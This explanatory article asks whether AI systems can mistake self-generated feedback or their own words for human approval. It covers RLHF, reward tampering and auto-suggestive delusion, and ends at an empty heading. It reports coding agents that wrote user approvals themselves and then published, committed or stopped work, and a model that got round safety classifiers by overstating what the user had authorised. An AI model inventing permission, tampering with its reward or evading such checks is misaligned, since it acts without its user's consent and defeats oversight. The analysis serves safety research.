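# Can an AI Mistake Its Own Feedback for Human Feedback, and Can a Physical Interface Prevent It?

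## What would it mean for an AI to mistake its own feedback for a person's?

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of a system's behaviour, given to the system as a score, choice, correction or approval. Developers use it to teach behaviour that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact in an email. Self-generated feedback is a score, approval or instruction that the learning system, or a copy or part of it, produces. Source misattribution happens when a system treats a signal from one source as if it came from another, for example when an assistant mistakes its own approval for its user's.

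The error matters because approval often gives an AI permission to act as well as feedback to learn from. Several researchers have proposed physical devices, from buttons to signing hardware, to convey a person's judgement to a machine. Whether such a device helps depends on the fault, because several different faults can cause a machine's judgement to be used in place of a person's.

### From a judgement to an update

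Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions with high reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

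A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument measures tact, so a person has to judge. The obvious plan is to use each human judgement directly as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rejected this as far too expensive, because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a reward model instead: a model that learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the better clip. Software stored each choice in a database along with the two clips. The reward model then had to find scores that made the recorded choices probable, under the rule

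P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. If the totals are 2 and 1, the rule gives clip A a 73% chance. The learning system trained against the predicted scores while people went on comparing new clips, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

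Language-model developers adopted the same arrangement. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, they train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. So in ordinary practice, most of the training already relies on a model's scores rather than direct human feedback. Lambert calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point so that it doesn't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

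### One press of a key

Suppose an assistant drafts emails, books travel and tidies files for one user. A keypad beside her keyboard has two keys, APPROVE and REJECT. She presses one after each piece of work, software logs the press, and a training program uses the log to improve the assistant.

Suppose she asks for an email cancelling a hotel booking, reads the draft and likes it. She presses the APPROVE key, which closes a switch. The keypad sends a code down its cable, and the computer turns the code into an event. The logging software looks up which draft was on the screen and writes a row containing the request, the draft, the time, the word APPROVE, and "user" as the source. That night the training program reads the row, converts APPROVE into a reward of 1 (REJECT would have become 0), and uses the reward to update the assistant. The feedback channel is the whole path from her hand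 to the updated assistant.

In one of the simplest training methods, the adjustment for a draft is proportional to (r − b) × g, where r is the reward, b is the recent average reward, and g is the direction of change that makes the draft more probable. If she has been approving seven drafts in ten, b is 0.7, so an APPROVE pushes the assistant towards such drafts with a weight of 0.3, and a REJECT pushes it away with a weight of 0.7. If the developers use a reward model, they train it on the row, and her one press affects the scores of thousands of drafts she will never read.

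Neither calculation has a term for who pressed the key, so a 1 that a stray program wrote into the log changes the assistant exactly as the user's 1 does.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses an automated personal assistant much like this one. It distinguishes the true feedback, which the supervisor gives, from the observed feedback, which the agent receives. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the two are always equal. The paper's simulator, built at DeepMind, drops this assumption by storing the reward as the distance between two blocks in a virtual room. The agent can push the blocks and change the reading without changing the supervisor's judgement. With the keypad, the two kinds of feedback can differ if a switch sticks, if software matches a press to the wrong draft, or if a program with write permission changes the log.

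A gap of this kind is not yet a mistake by the assistant, because the update is arithmetic and doesn't represent who sent the signal. To be wrong about the sender, the assistant needs a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including what reward will arrive and why. A reward model might rate the hotel email highly, and a world model might predict that no press will come before Monday because the user is travelling. The thermostat can learn its rule without a world model, so it could not misattribute a signal even if its makers fed it the wrong one.

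There is some evidence that language models form world models as a by-product of prediction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI systems lie, cites Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello that maintains an internal representation of the board. Representing where an approval came from is the same kind of thing, though it is a large step beyond representing a board.

### What "believe" can mean

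For the keypad's purposes, the assistant believes that a person sent a signal when it predicts, reports and acts as it would if a person had sent it. This definition makes no claim about whether the assistant is conscious. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) similarly ties belief to a disposition to reason and act consistently with a proposition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a map of what influences what, together with probabilities. The misled assistant's map has an arrow from the user's judgement to the row in the log, but the arrow should start at the assistant's own software.

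Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs even in this thin sense, because the models only predict the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans track the truth in some domains as a means to it. They leave open whether language models do the same. They propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), which it can meet to varying degrees. Use bears most on the keypad, because an internal tag for "a person sent this" matters little if the assistant never uses it when deciding what to do.

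Predictions, reports and actions can also disagree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a language model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the fact in related work, kept to it when challenged, and showed internal activity similar to its response to true statements. When they planted the fact through instructions alone, the model used it in tasks such as writing code for an oven, but often abandoned it in an argument. Training on many synthetic documents planted the facts more firmly. Even so, a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

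So an assistant whose instructions state that every approval comes from the user may act as if that were true without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines a related distinction, between a model that only plays a role and one that has adopted the role as its own. It is therefore safest to treat belief as a matter of degree and, when the three signs conflict, to describe the conflict rather than force a verdict.

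### A test with the keypad unplugged

An example from Friedl and colleagues suggests how to look for the difference. An AI that answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. If its score depends on the actual wind, which its developers check at another station, a capable system will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. It can do this because its model represents the wind separately from the reading.

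Suppose experimenters give the keypad assistant a self-check routine that rates its drafts and can write APPROVE into the log in the same format as a real press. The assistant can see when the routine runs and whether the keypad is connected. One evening the experimenters unplug the keypad, send the user home and run the routine. On another evening they leave the routine off, and the user presses the key herself. Each time they ask the assistant whether she will remember approving the draft and who approved it. They also note whether it sends the email, given her standing instruction to send nothing she has not approved. If on both evenings it predicts that she will remember, names her as the approver and sends the email, it is treating the routine's output as her judgement.

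The experimenters have to score the assistant's answers against what the user actually did. If they score against the log, "she approved it" counts as correct on both evenings, and the assistant has a reason to give that answer whatever its world model contains.

Reports are the weakest of the three signs, because an assistant that knows the source could lie about it. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept can earn the same feedback as an honest one. The theorem does not establish how often such agents occur in practice.

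A choice that gives up reward is harder to fake. Suppose the user is away on Tuesday while the routine runs, and at her desk on Wednesday with the routine switched off. The assistant can choose which day to do most of its work. If it believes the approvals come from her, it should expect none on Tuesday and choose Wednesday. If it knows the routine writes them and wants them anyway, it should choose Tuesday. But an assistant that knows the source and cares only about her real judgement would also choose Wednesday, so the choice has to be interpreted alongside the predictions from the two evenings.

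### Four faults, four remedies

Source misattribution is an error in the assistant's beliefs. An assistant whose only goal is to follow the user's wishes may still send the email because it wrongly believes she approved it. Researchers have reported that language models make related mistakes about which words came from the user. Better goals would not help such an assistant, which needs evidence about where signals come from and a learning method that does not treat its own output as new information from someone else.

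Reward tampering means gaining reward by changing the process that produces or delivers it, instead of doing the task. An agent can do this without any false belief. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives and tries to increase. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out that it can write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. This agent understands its situation, as can the agent in the delusion box, a thought experiment about an agent that can choose its own inputs. The paper does not count gaming a reward function as tampering. For example, an assistant that gets a real APPROVE with a confident but wrong summary has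 exploited the user's judgement but left the channel alone.

An assistant that tampers with its feedback already knows where the signal comes from, so telling it the source won't stop the tampering. Its designers can instead put the log out of its reach or change what it pursues. Everitt and colleagues take the second approach, looking for designs in which tampering no longer helps the agent achieve its goal, however capable the agent becomes.

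Designers sometimes have a machine do the judging, deliberately and openly. Any pipeline with a reward model does this in part. Christiano and colleagues ran comparison experiments in which a program answered the queries in place of people, and they reported those results separately. Lambert describes training in which a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria. If the keypad assistant's developers let a copy of the assistant score its drafts overnight, the feedback is self-generated, but nobody has mistaken its source. The copy's scores can still drift away from what the user would have said, so the developers have to keep checking them against fresh human judgements. A more secure keypad would not help, because the overnight scores never pass through it.

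The fourth fault is in the records. Suppose a developer writes a script that presses APPROVE during a demonstration, and nobody deletes the resulting rows, which are all labeled "user". In a log of 1,000 rows, 200 come from the script. The user approved 500 of the other 800 drafts, a rate of 62.5%, but the log shows 70%, so a reward model fitted to it overestimates how easy she is to please. This can happen even if the assistant has no beliefs about where the feedback came from, and changing its goals or world model would not correct the rows. Somebody has to trace each row to its origin, correct the labels and retrain on the corrected log. A channel that attached proof of origin at the moment of each press would make that job much easier.

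Tampering can also lead to an honest mistake. If an assistant adds false approvals to the log, a later version that reads the log to learn who approved what may think they came from the user.

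## How can a learner come to treat its own output as evidence from a person?

A sequence model, a program that learns to predict the next item in a series, can mistake its own output for evidence from a person just by reading back what it wrote, even if nobody has put a false approval in a log. A language model is a sequence model that gives each possible next word a probability. Software picks a word at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling) and adds it to the input for the next prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this loop goes wrong when the model has learned by imitating people who knew more than it does. The model treats its own sampled output as evidence from the informed person it imitates, an error called an auto-suggestive delusion.

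### Imitating someone who knew more

Their smallest example has two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of her play, which include the box she opened and what she found in it, but not what she knew.

The model is a faultless predictor of the expert. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once she opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because she knows where the prize is and would only open that box. When the model plays in her place and samples box 1, it applies the same rule and is again certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain if it had sampled box 2. The true chance is one half, because the model picked the box at random, without knowing where the prize was.

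The prize's location is a hidden variable because it shaped the records without appearing in them. It is also a confounder because it influenced both the expert's choice and what she found, which made her choice good evidence of the location. The model's choice has no connection with the location, but the model still calculates its probabilities as if it had the same connection as hers. A larger model with more records would only reproduce the connection between the expert's choice and the location more exactly.

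None of this requires the model to have a concept of an expert. It makes the same prediction as it would if an informed person had opened the box, and prediction is one of the three signs of belief used in the keypad test.

### Two ways to count an action

Write θ for the hidden variable, a for the action and o for whatever the system observes afterwards. Conditioning treats the action as something the system has seen, and asks which values of θ would have made it likely:

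P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(a | θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

The sum runs over every possible value θ′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Intervention treats the action as something set from outside the process that produced the records. The notation for this is do(a), and the update becomes:

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the informed person would choose a if θ were true. The first formula includes it because her choice is evidence about θ. The second leaves it out because the system sampled a without knowing θ, so the choice carries no information about θ. In the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." Both formulas therefore keep P(o | θ, a), because the contents of an open box are good evidence whoever opened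 it.

A second example shows how much the extra factor can mislead a model over time. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. A fairly good expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues ran a model three times under each rule, having it imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. Under conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm paid out only five times. Under intervention, all three runs had mostly settled on the best arm by the end.

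The expert's probabilities explain why the model stuck with one arm in this run. Each time the model samples an arm and treats the pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds on that arm against any other by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that it has found the best arm with every losing pull.

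Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it takes the agent's action as given and infers nothing about the world from it. The delusion can arise in systems that first learn to predict what people do and then act on those predictions, which is how developers usually turn a language model into an assistant.

### From 0.5 to 0.994 with no human input

Suppose the keypad assistant learned from transcripts of human assistants who had also spoken to their clients by phone, and the transcripts leave out the calls. The user writes "please sort out the hotel". She may want draft A, which cancels the booking, or draft B, which moves it to a later date, and the assistant gives each a probability of 50%. In the transcripts, the human assistants chose the right draft 95% of the time. Clients approved right drafts 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time.

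The assistant samples draft A. If it conditions on the draft as though one of those well-informed people had written it, its belief that she wants A becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Now suppose the software fails to stop it there. The next item in most transcripts is the client's verdict, so the assistant goes on to write one. Given its new belief, the word "approve" has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and it samples that word. If it then reads the word as hers, its belief becomes

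0.95 × 0.9 / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.994.

The user has contributed nothing since her request. If the assistant had happened to sample draft B, the same steps would have made it just as sure that she wanted to move the booking. If it treats the draft and the verdict as interventions, both factors drop out of the calculation and its belief stays at 0.5. A single real approval then raises it to 0.9.

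| Event | Belief in A, own output read as a person's | Belief in A, own output treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The assistant samples draft A | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The assistant samples "approve" | 0.994 | 0.5 |
| The user then presses APPROVE | 0.9994 | 0.9 |
| The user presses REJECT instead | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The worrying case is a real rejection, in the bottom row. The assistant that intervenes lowers its probability that she wants to cancel to 0.1 and would offer draft B. The deluded assistant's probability is still 0.95, higher than the other's would be after a real approval. If the deluded assistant has standing permission to send whatever she approves, it may have sent the email before she reached the keypad.

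This error is hard to see in averages. Over many such requests, the assistant samples draft A half the time and ends that step with a belief in A of 0.95, and samples draft B the other half and ends with a belief in A of 0.05. Its average belief in A is 0.5, which is correct. You can see the error only by comparing the assistant's confidence in the draft it sampled, 95%, with how often the user wanted that draft, 50%.

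### A padlock with five unknown switches

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced the delusion. Their game is a padlock with 15 two-way switches, which opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions and the player flips one per turn. The first ten bits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. The researchers generated records of expert players who knew the whole code and so never needed more than 15 moves. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those records. It could learn the ten fixed bits, but its training data did not reveal the other five in advance.

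An expert who flips one of the last five switches sets it correctly. The model is guessing when it flips one, but it still predicts that the lock will open. In the paper's smaller example, which has three unknown switches, the model predicts success with a probability close to 100% after trying only four of the eight possible settings.

To measure the delusion, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for whether the lock would be open at the next step with the true probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The trained model scored 1.3863, about the same as a model that is certain of something with a true probability of one in four, which would score the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.386).

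The researchers then let the model play, labelled each game in which it did not find the code as a failure, and trained it further on those games. The measure fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of its former value. The model found the code about as often as before, in 17.05% of games compared with 16.28%. This fits the theory, since practice can teach a model that it is guessing without revealing the answer. A comparison model trained only on random play found the code in only 0.049% of games, so the expert records were well worth using despite the delusion they caused.

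This early result comes from one small network and a toy game, and the paper leaves full-scale language models to future work. The paper also contains a proof that retraining on the system's own actions removes this kind of confounding. The proof assumes that the hidden variable is set independently of what the system does, and that the system sees the real outcome of each action.

The second assumption matters because training a model on its own output can also do the opposite. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on text full of its own writing would only confirm its delusions. The keypad assistant shows how both claims can be true. It has learned from the transcripts to expect approval of draft A 86% of the time. If it retrains on drafts it sampled itself, together with the user's real presses, it will see approvals only half the time and will correct the figure. If it retrains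 on the same drafts with verdicts it wrote itself, 86% of them will be approvals, which will seem to confirm the false figure.

### Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments with full-scale language models address the question less directly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats its own earlier answer as evidence when it reads that answer again. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and in some cases added advice attributed to another model.

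If a model treated its first answer as an intervention, seeing that answer again should make no difference. It made a large difference for Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When the answer was shown, its confidence in that answer was about 0.21 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had learned nothing new. Across all conditions, it changed its mind 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. On an easy task, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not merely copying.

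The next experiment suggests that this result, though it resembles the delusion, has a different cause. When the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model of similar size, the effect disappeared. The model changed its mind 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. If it had been mistaking its own answer for an outsider's, being told that an outsider wrote the answer should not have removed the effect. Kumaran and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly found that models rated an action as safer and more correct if it appeared in their own turn of the conversation, and that the bias was strongest for actions they had just generated. In both experiments the models gave their own output too much weight, apparently because it was theirs.

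An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to the mechanism in the formulas. The researchers gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors there were in a model's history, the worse it did on the hundredth turn. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a clean history, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

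The hidden variable in this result may be the writer's competence. In human text, a run of mistakes is good evidence that the author is careless and will probably make more. A model that conditions on its own history would draw the same inference about itself, and Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. But inferring that an author is careless is very different from inferring that a user approves, and the study didn't test what the models believed about a person.

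The effect also has limits. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering stayed accurate even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task rather than simply continue the text, which would agree with the padlock result. Or the models may do better because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the input. Removing old turns also helped models without this training, so the second reason probably explains part of the improvement. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could still keep an accurate counter when it only had to add one each time, although it had failed to keep an accurate running total.

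Another group of tests checks whether a model's predictions drift as it reads its own samples. If a model handles probabilities consistently, its predictions should not drift on average, which is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested for this property by giving models 100 data points and letting them generate 50 more, 80 times. The paper notes that a proper test needs a model that cannot tell its own samples from the data it was given, and that GPT-4's interface marks the difference. A model can pass such a test and still be deluded, because the test checks only whether it treats its samples consistently as data. The keypad assistant, for example, would pass because its average belief is 0.5.

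*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related measure, the degree to which a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change as it reasons. A positive score means that reasoning tends to strengthen whatever belief the model started with. The assistant would score zero as long as it sampled in proportion to its probabilities. If it always chose the most likely draft, a starting belief of 0.6 would rise to about 0.97 every time, which the measure would detect. In general, detecting the delusion requires an outside record of what was true, such as the padlock's code or the user's own account of what she wanted.

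### When the error does not arise

The delusion occurs only if a hidden variable links the demonstrator's actions to what happens next. Without one, the factor P(a | θ) is harmless. If the human assistants in the transcripts had also been guessing, they would have written draft A half the time whatever the client wanted, so the factor would be 0.5 in both cases and would cancel.

Observations can also reveal the hidden variable. Suppose the user writes "please cancel the hotel", and the assistant's belief in draft A is 0.99 before it writes anything. Treating its own draft as a demonstrator's would raise that belief to 0.9995. The formula is still wrong, but the error is now less than 0.01, down from 0.45. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in the many settings where observations provide enough information about the task. They expect serious trouble where the observations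 are ambiguous and the system cannot gather more. An assistant that can ask "cancel or move?" can easily resolve the ambiguity, provided that it waits for the user's answer.

In a third case, the action causes the fact being inferred. If the assistant books the 9 a.m. train, it can properly infer from the booking which train the user will take, because the booking determined the train. So whether an action is evidence about θ depends on which caused which, and the system can't learn that from the records alone.

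Approval is a hard case in all these respects. The learner often can't see what the user wants, and her request often doesn't specify it. The learner also can't make her want a draft by writing it.

### What the system has to know about its own words

The theoretical remedy of deleting one factor doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which has learned a single function from all the text so far to the next word and so has no separate factor to delete. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word that arrived from outside and the same word produced by the system as two different symbols. Three words with two possible values each give 8 possible histories. If each word can also come from either source, there are 64, and the model has to learn what follows each of them. In a conversation, either party might use almost any word, so training has to cover both versions of almost every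 word.

The paper's method for training this distinction is called counterfactual teaching. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible draft, samples one, and keeps it in its history. An expert who knows what the client wants then reveals which draft she would have written. The training program scores the assistant on the probability it gave to her draft, then discards her draft, so the conversation continues from the assistant's own. Over many conversations, the assistant learns that its own drafts are not evidence of what the client wants, because it would write them the same way whatever the client wanted. It still learns from the client's replies.

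The drawback is that the expert has to be present and informed throughout. Stored transcripts can't replace her. If the transcript has draft A and the assistant samples draft B, the client's replies in the rest of the transcript are to an email the assistant didn't write. Switching to another transcript that contains draft B doesn't help, because that client may have wanted something else. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. The approach that Douglas and colleagues tested needs real outcomes instead of an expert.

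All of these methods depend on a reliable record of which tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) the system produced. Human brains may keep a similar record. Ortega and colleagues point to the hypothesis that the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command. This copy would keep people from mistaking their own movements for outside events, and would explain why they can't tickle themselves. The software running a language model has the equivalent information when it samples each token. Chat systems pass some of it on through role labels, which mark the source of each piece of text in the input.

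The difficulty is keeping information about an output's source and using it later. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words a user had supplied. The models identified their own words almost perfectly when they had little to remember, but they lost that advantage after a delay in the conversation.

Assistants that keep notes about their users can also lose track of who said something when they write the note. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant had suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user never accepted the suggestion, but the memory system stored it as her preference. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the supposed preference without checking, and one told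 her it was doing so "per your preference". In another case, the memory system kept the original conversation, including an assistant's suggestion about returns and the user's response, but neither was among the five memories it retrieved when the user later asked to return four scarves.

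## Do language models mistake their own words for the user's?

Users of AI coding tools have reported that models sometimes mistake their own words for the user's, and developers have confirmed parts of those reports. In the most worrying cases, a model asked for permission, wrote the user's answer itself and then acted on it. The words were in the current conversation, not in a faulty memory note like the one that led an assistant to credit its user with a taste in audiobooks. Either the model misread who was speaking, or the software around it mislabeled the speaker.

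### One stream of text, divided by labels

The keypad assistant's user sees a chat as separate messages, but the model receives it as one long sequence of tokens. Software builds this sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the results of tools such as a web browser, and the model's own earlier output, with a role label before each piece. The model then writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends its turn. The software then stops it and waits for the user. When she replies, the software adds her message to the end of the sequence and sends the whole sequence to the model again.

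*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts language models with people, who can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because only the speech arrives through their ears. A model receives its own words in the same sequence as everyone else's, so it can tell them apart only by the labels and the text itself.

The speaker labels began as a formatting trick. In 2020, people got useful answers from GPT-3 by laying out their questions like a script, with a name before each speaker's lines. ChatGPT's developers turned the names into special tokens that only software can insert. If a user types a label, the provider's software can treat it as ordinary text, so the model never receives the special token.

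Labels also indicate how much authority a piece of text has. Developers train models to follow the user's text as instructions, to give the system prompt priority over it, and to treat text from tools as information. Text under the user label can therefore give the model permission to act. Suppose the keypad assistant asks in the chat, "Shall I send it?" The user can give permission by replying "yes, send it", but if the assistant writes those words itself and mistakes them for hers, it will send the email without her permission.

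Some programs pause before a risky command until the user presses a key. Because this check runs outside the model, a model that mistakes its own words for the user's can't get past it by itself, but users can switch the check off.

### What users reported in 2026

The best-known cases come from Gareth Dwyer, a programmer who had been running coding agents with their permission checks switched off. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two incidents from January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article with the typos. When he asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

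In the other incident, the agent had only partly finished a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then replied to itself as though it were Dwyer. Writing as him, it thanked the agent, told it to stop and said he would check the remaining routes himself.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects some similar stories that other users had shared by April. One model wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, an AI chip the user was running, and then claimed the user had given the order. Another was translating a program and asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's permanent record). While it waited, several background commands finished. It then wrote an enthusiastic go-ahead in the user's name and treated that text as approval.

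*Edward James Young's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports the same behaviour in Claude Code when it was monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent wrote itself messages with a prefix marking them as a human's, and then acted on them. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs. Young and a colleague saw this with the models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

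These are all anecdotes, and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often models make this mistake. Dwyer also suspected that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

A commenter under Young's post worried that a model that invents a user's permission to skip a difficult test no longer has to choose between obeying and cutting corners. The reported messages do look convenient, since they told the model to publish, stop searching or commit. But that selection may explain the pattern, because users probably wouldn't complain about an invented "no, keep searching" that wasted only a few minutes. Testing whether the inventions favour the model would require collecting every user-like message it wrote in a large sample of sessions and comparing how many granted permission with how many refused it.

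The models' later statements are also hard to interpret. In the typo case, the agent acted as if Dwyer had given the instruction and later reported that he had, so two of the three signs of belief agree. Another commenter on Young's post described an agent that wrote itself permission to commit. When the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, the agent immediately agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it would disregard it. It may have recognised its own words, but a model that tends to agree with its user would have given the same answer. Asking the agent "who approved this commit?" before anyone objects would be a better test.

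### Did the software or the model make the mistake?

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. He thought it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model was so sure he had written them. He later added an update reporting doubts about this explanation, because people had seen similar problems with other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website. The problem seemed to occur when a conversation approached the limit on how much text the model can take in.

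Reports from several products make a bug in one company's harness a less likely explanation, although two companies can make similar mistakes. The wording of the messages is also a clue, because "Please deploy" sounds like a user, whereas a model's internal reasoning more often discusses what the user wants.

If the model is at fault, its early training may explain why it writes in the user's voice. It first learned to predict text of every kind, including both sides of a conversation. Later training on chats scores only the model's own turns, and the software normally stops it before the user's turn begins. But a model can write a user-like reply within its own turn, without producing the marker that would stop it. When it reads the reply back, it may treat the words as evidence from an informed person, which is the error behind an auto-suggestive delusion.

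The screenshots in these reports can't show whether a model mistook its own words for the user's, because an app may display a message under a different label than the model received. An investigator would need a record of what the user typed, the exact tokens the model produced, and the complete input the software gave it at the next step. For an unexplained "yes, commit", those records could show any of the following:

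| What the records show | Where the mistake happened |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the words, and the next input has them under the assistant label | The model misread its own words |
| The model wrote the words, and the next input has them under the user label | The software mislabelled them |
| Neither the model nor the user wrote the words, but the next input has them under the user label | The software inserted them |
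| The model wrote a marker that opens a user's turn, followed by the words, and the software let it continue | The model produced the false turn, and the software failed to stop it |

Even if the software applied the wrong label, the model might have made the same mistake with the right one. To check, the investigator could correct the label and run the model again several times from the same point. The label caused the error if the model now waits for the user, but if it still commits its work, it makes the mistake even when the label is right.

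### What the developers have confirmed

In one case, the developer found faults of both kinds. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a 2026 thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reported messages he had never sent. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered him options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared in his name, and the agent acted on it. Other messages were instructions to continue after an interruption.

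Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor was adding the "continue" message even after the model had finished its reply. The model was also repeating the tags that mark a user's message, and because the software did not neutralise them, the repeated tags could look like a real message. Together, the bugs created a loop that kept the agent running and used up part of the customer's quota. The staff later said that newer versions had made the unwanted "continue" messages much less common. The staff were still working on the invented user messages and could not say when that problem would be fixed.

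Anthropic's changes to Claude Code also address both explanations. According to Anthropic's release notes, one update fixed a labeling problem in which the program treated scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages that one program sends another when something happens) as keyboard input. After the fix, these inputs could no longer approve a pending action in the program's auto mode. Other updates stopped messages passed between sessions from carrying the user's permission.

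Another update, in version 2.1.205, changed the notice the model reads when a background task finishes, so that it also states that no human input has occurred. Anthropic gives the purpose as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Two of the anecdotes closely match this problem. In the translation project and in the case where the agent disowned the message, the agent had asked whether to commit, a background task had finished, and then an invented yes appeared. The notice arrived where the user's answer would normally be. The release note is good evidence that Anthropic considered invented approvals a real problem, though it gives neither a rate nor a cause.

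Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that publishes the model's test results, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". That category could include invented file contents and tool results as well as user messages. The card also reports rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Overstating a real permission is a different error from inventing one, and a model could do so without mistaking its own words for the user's.

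### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

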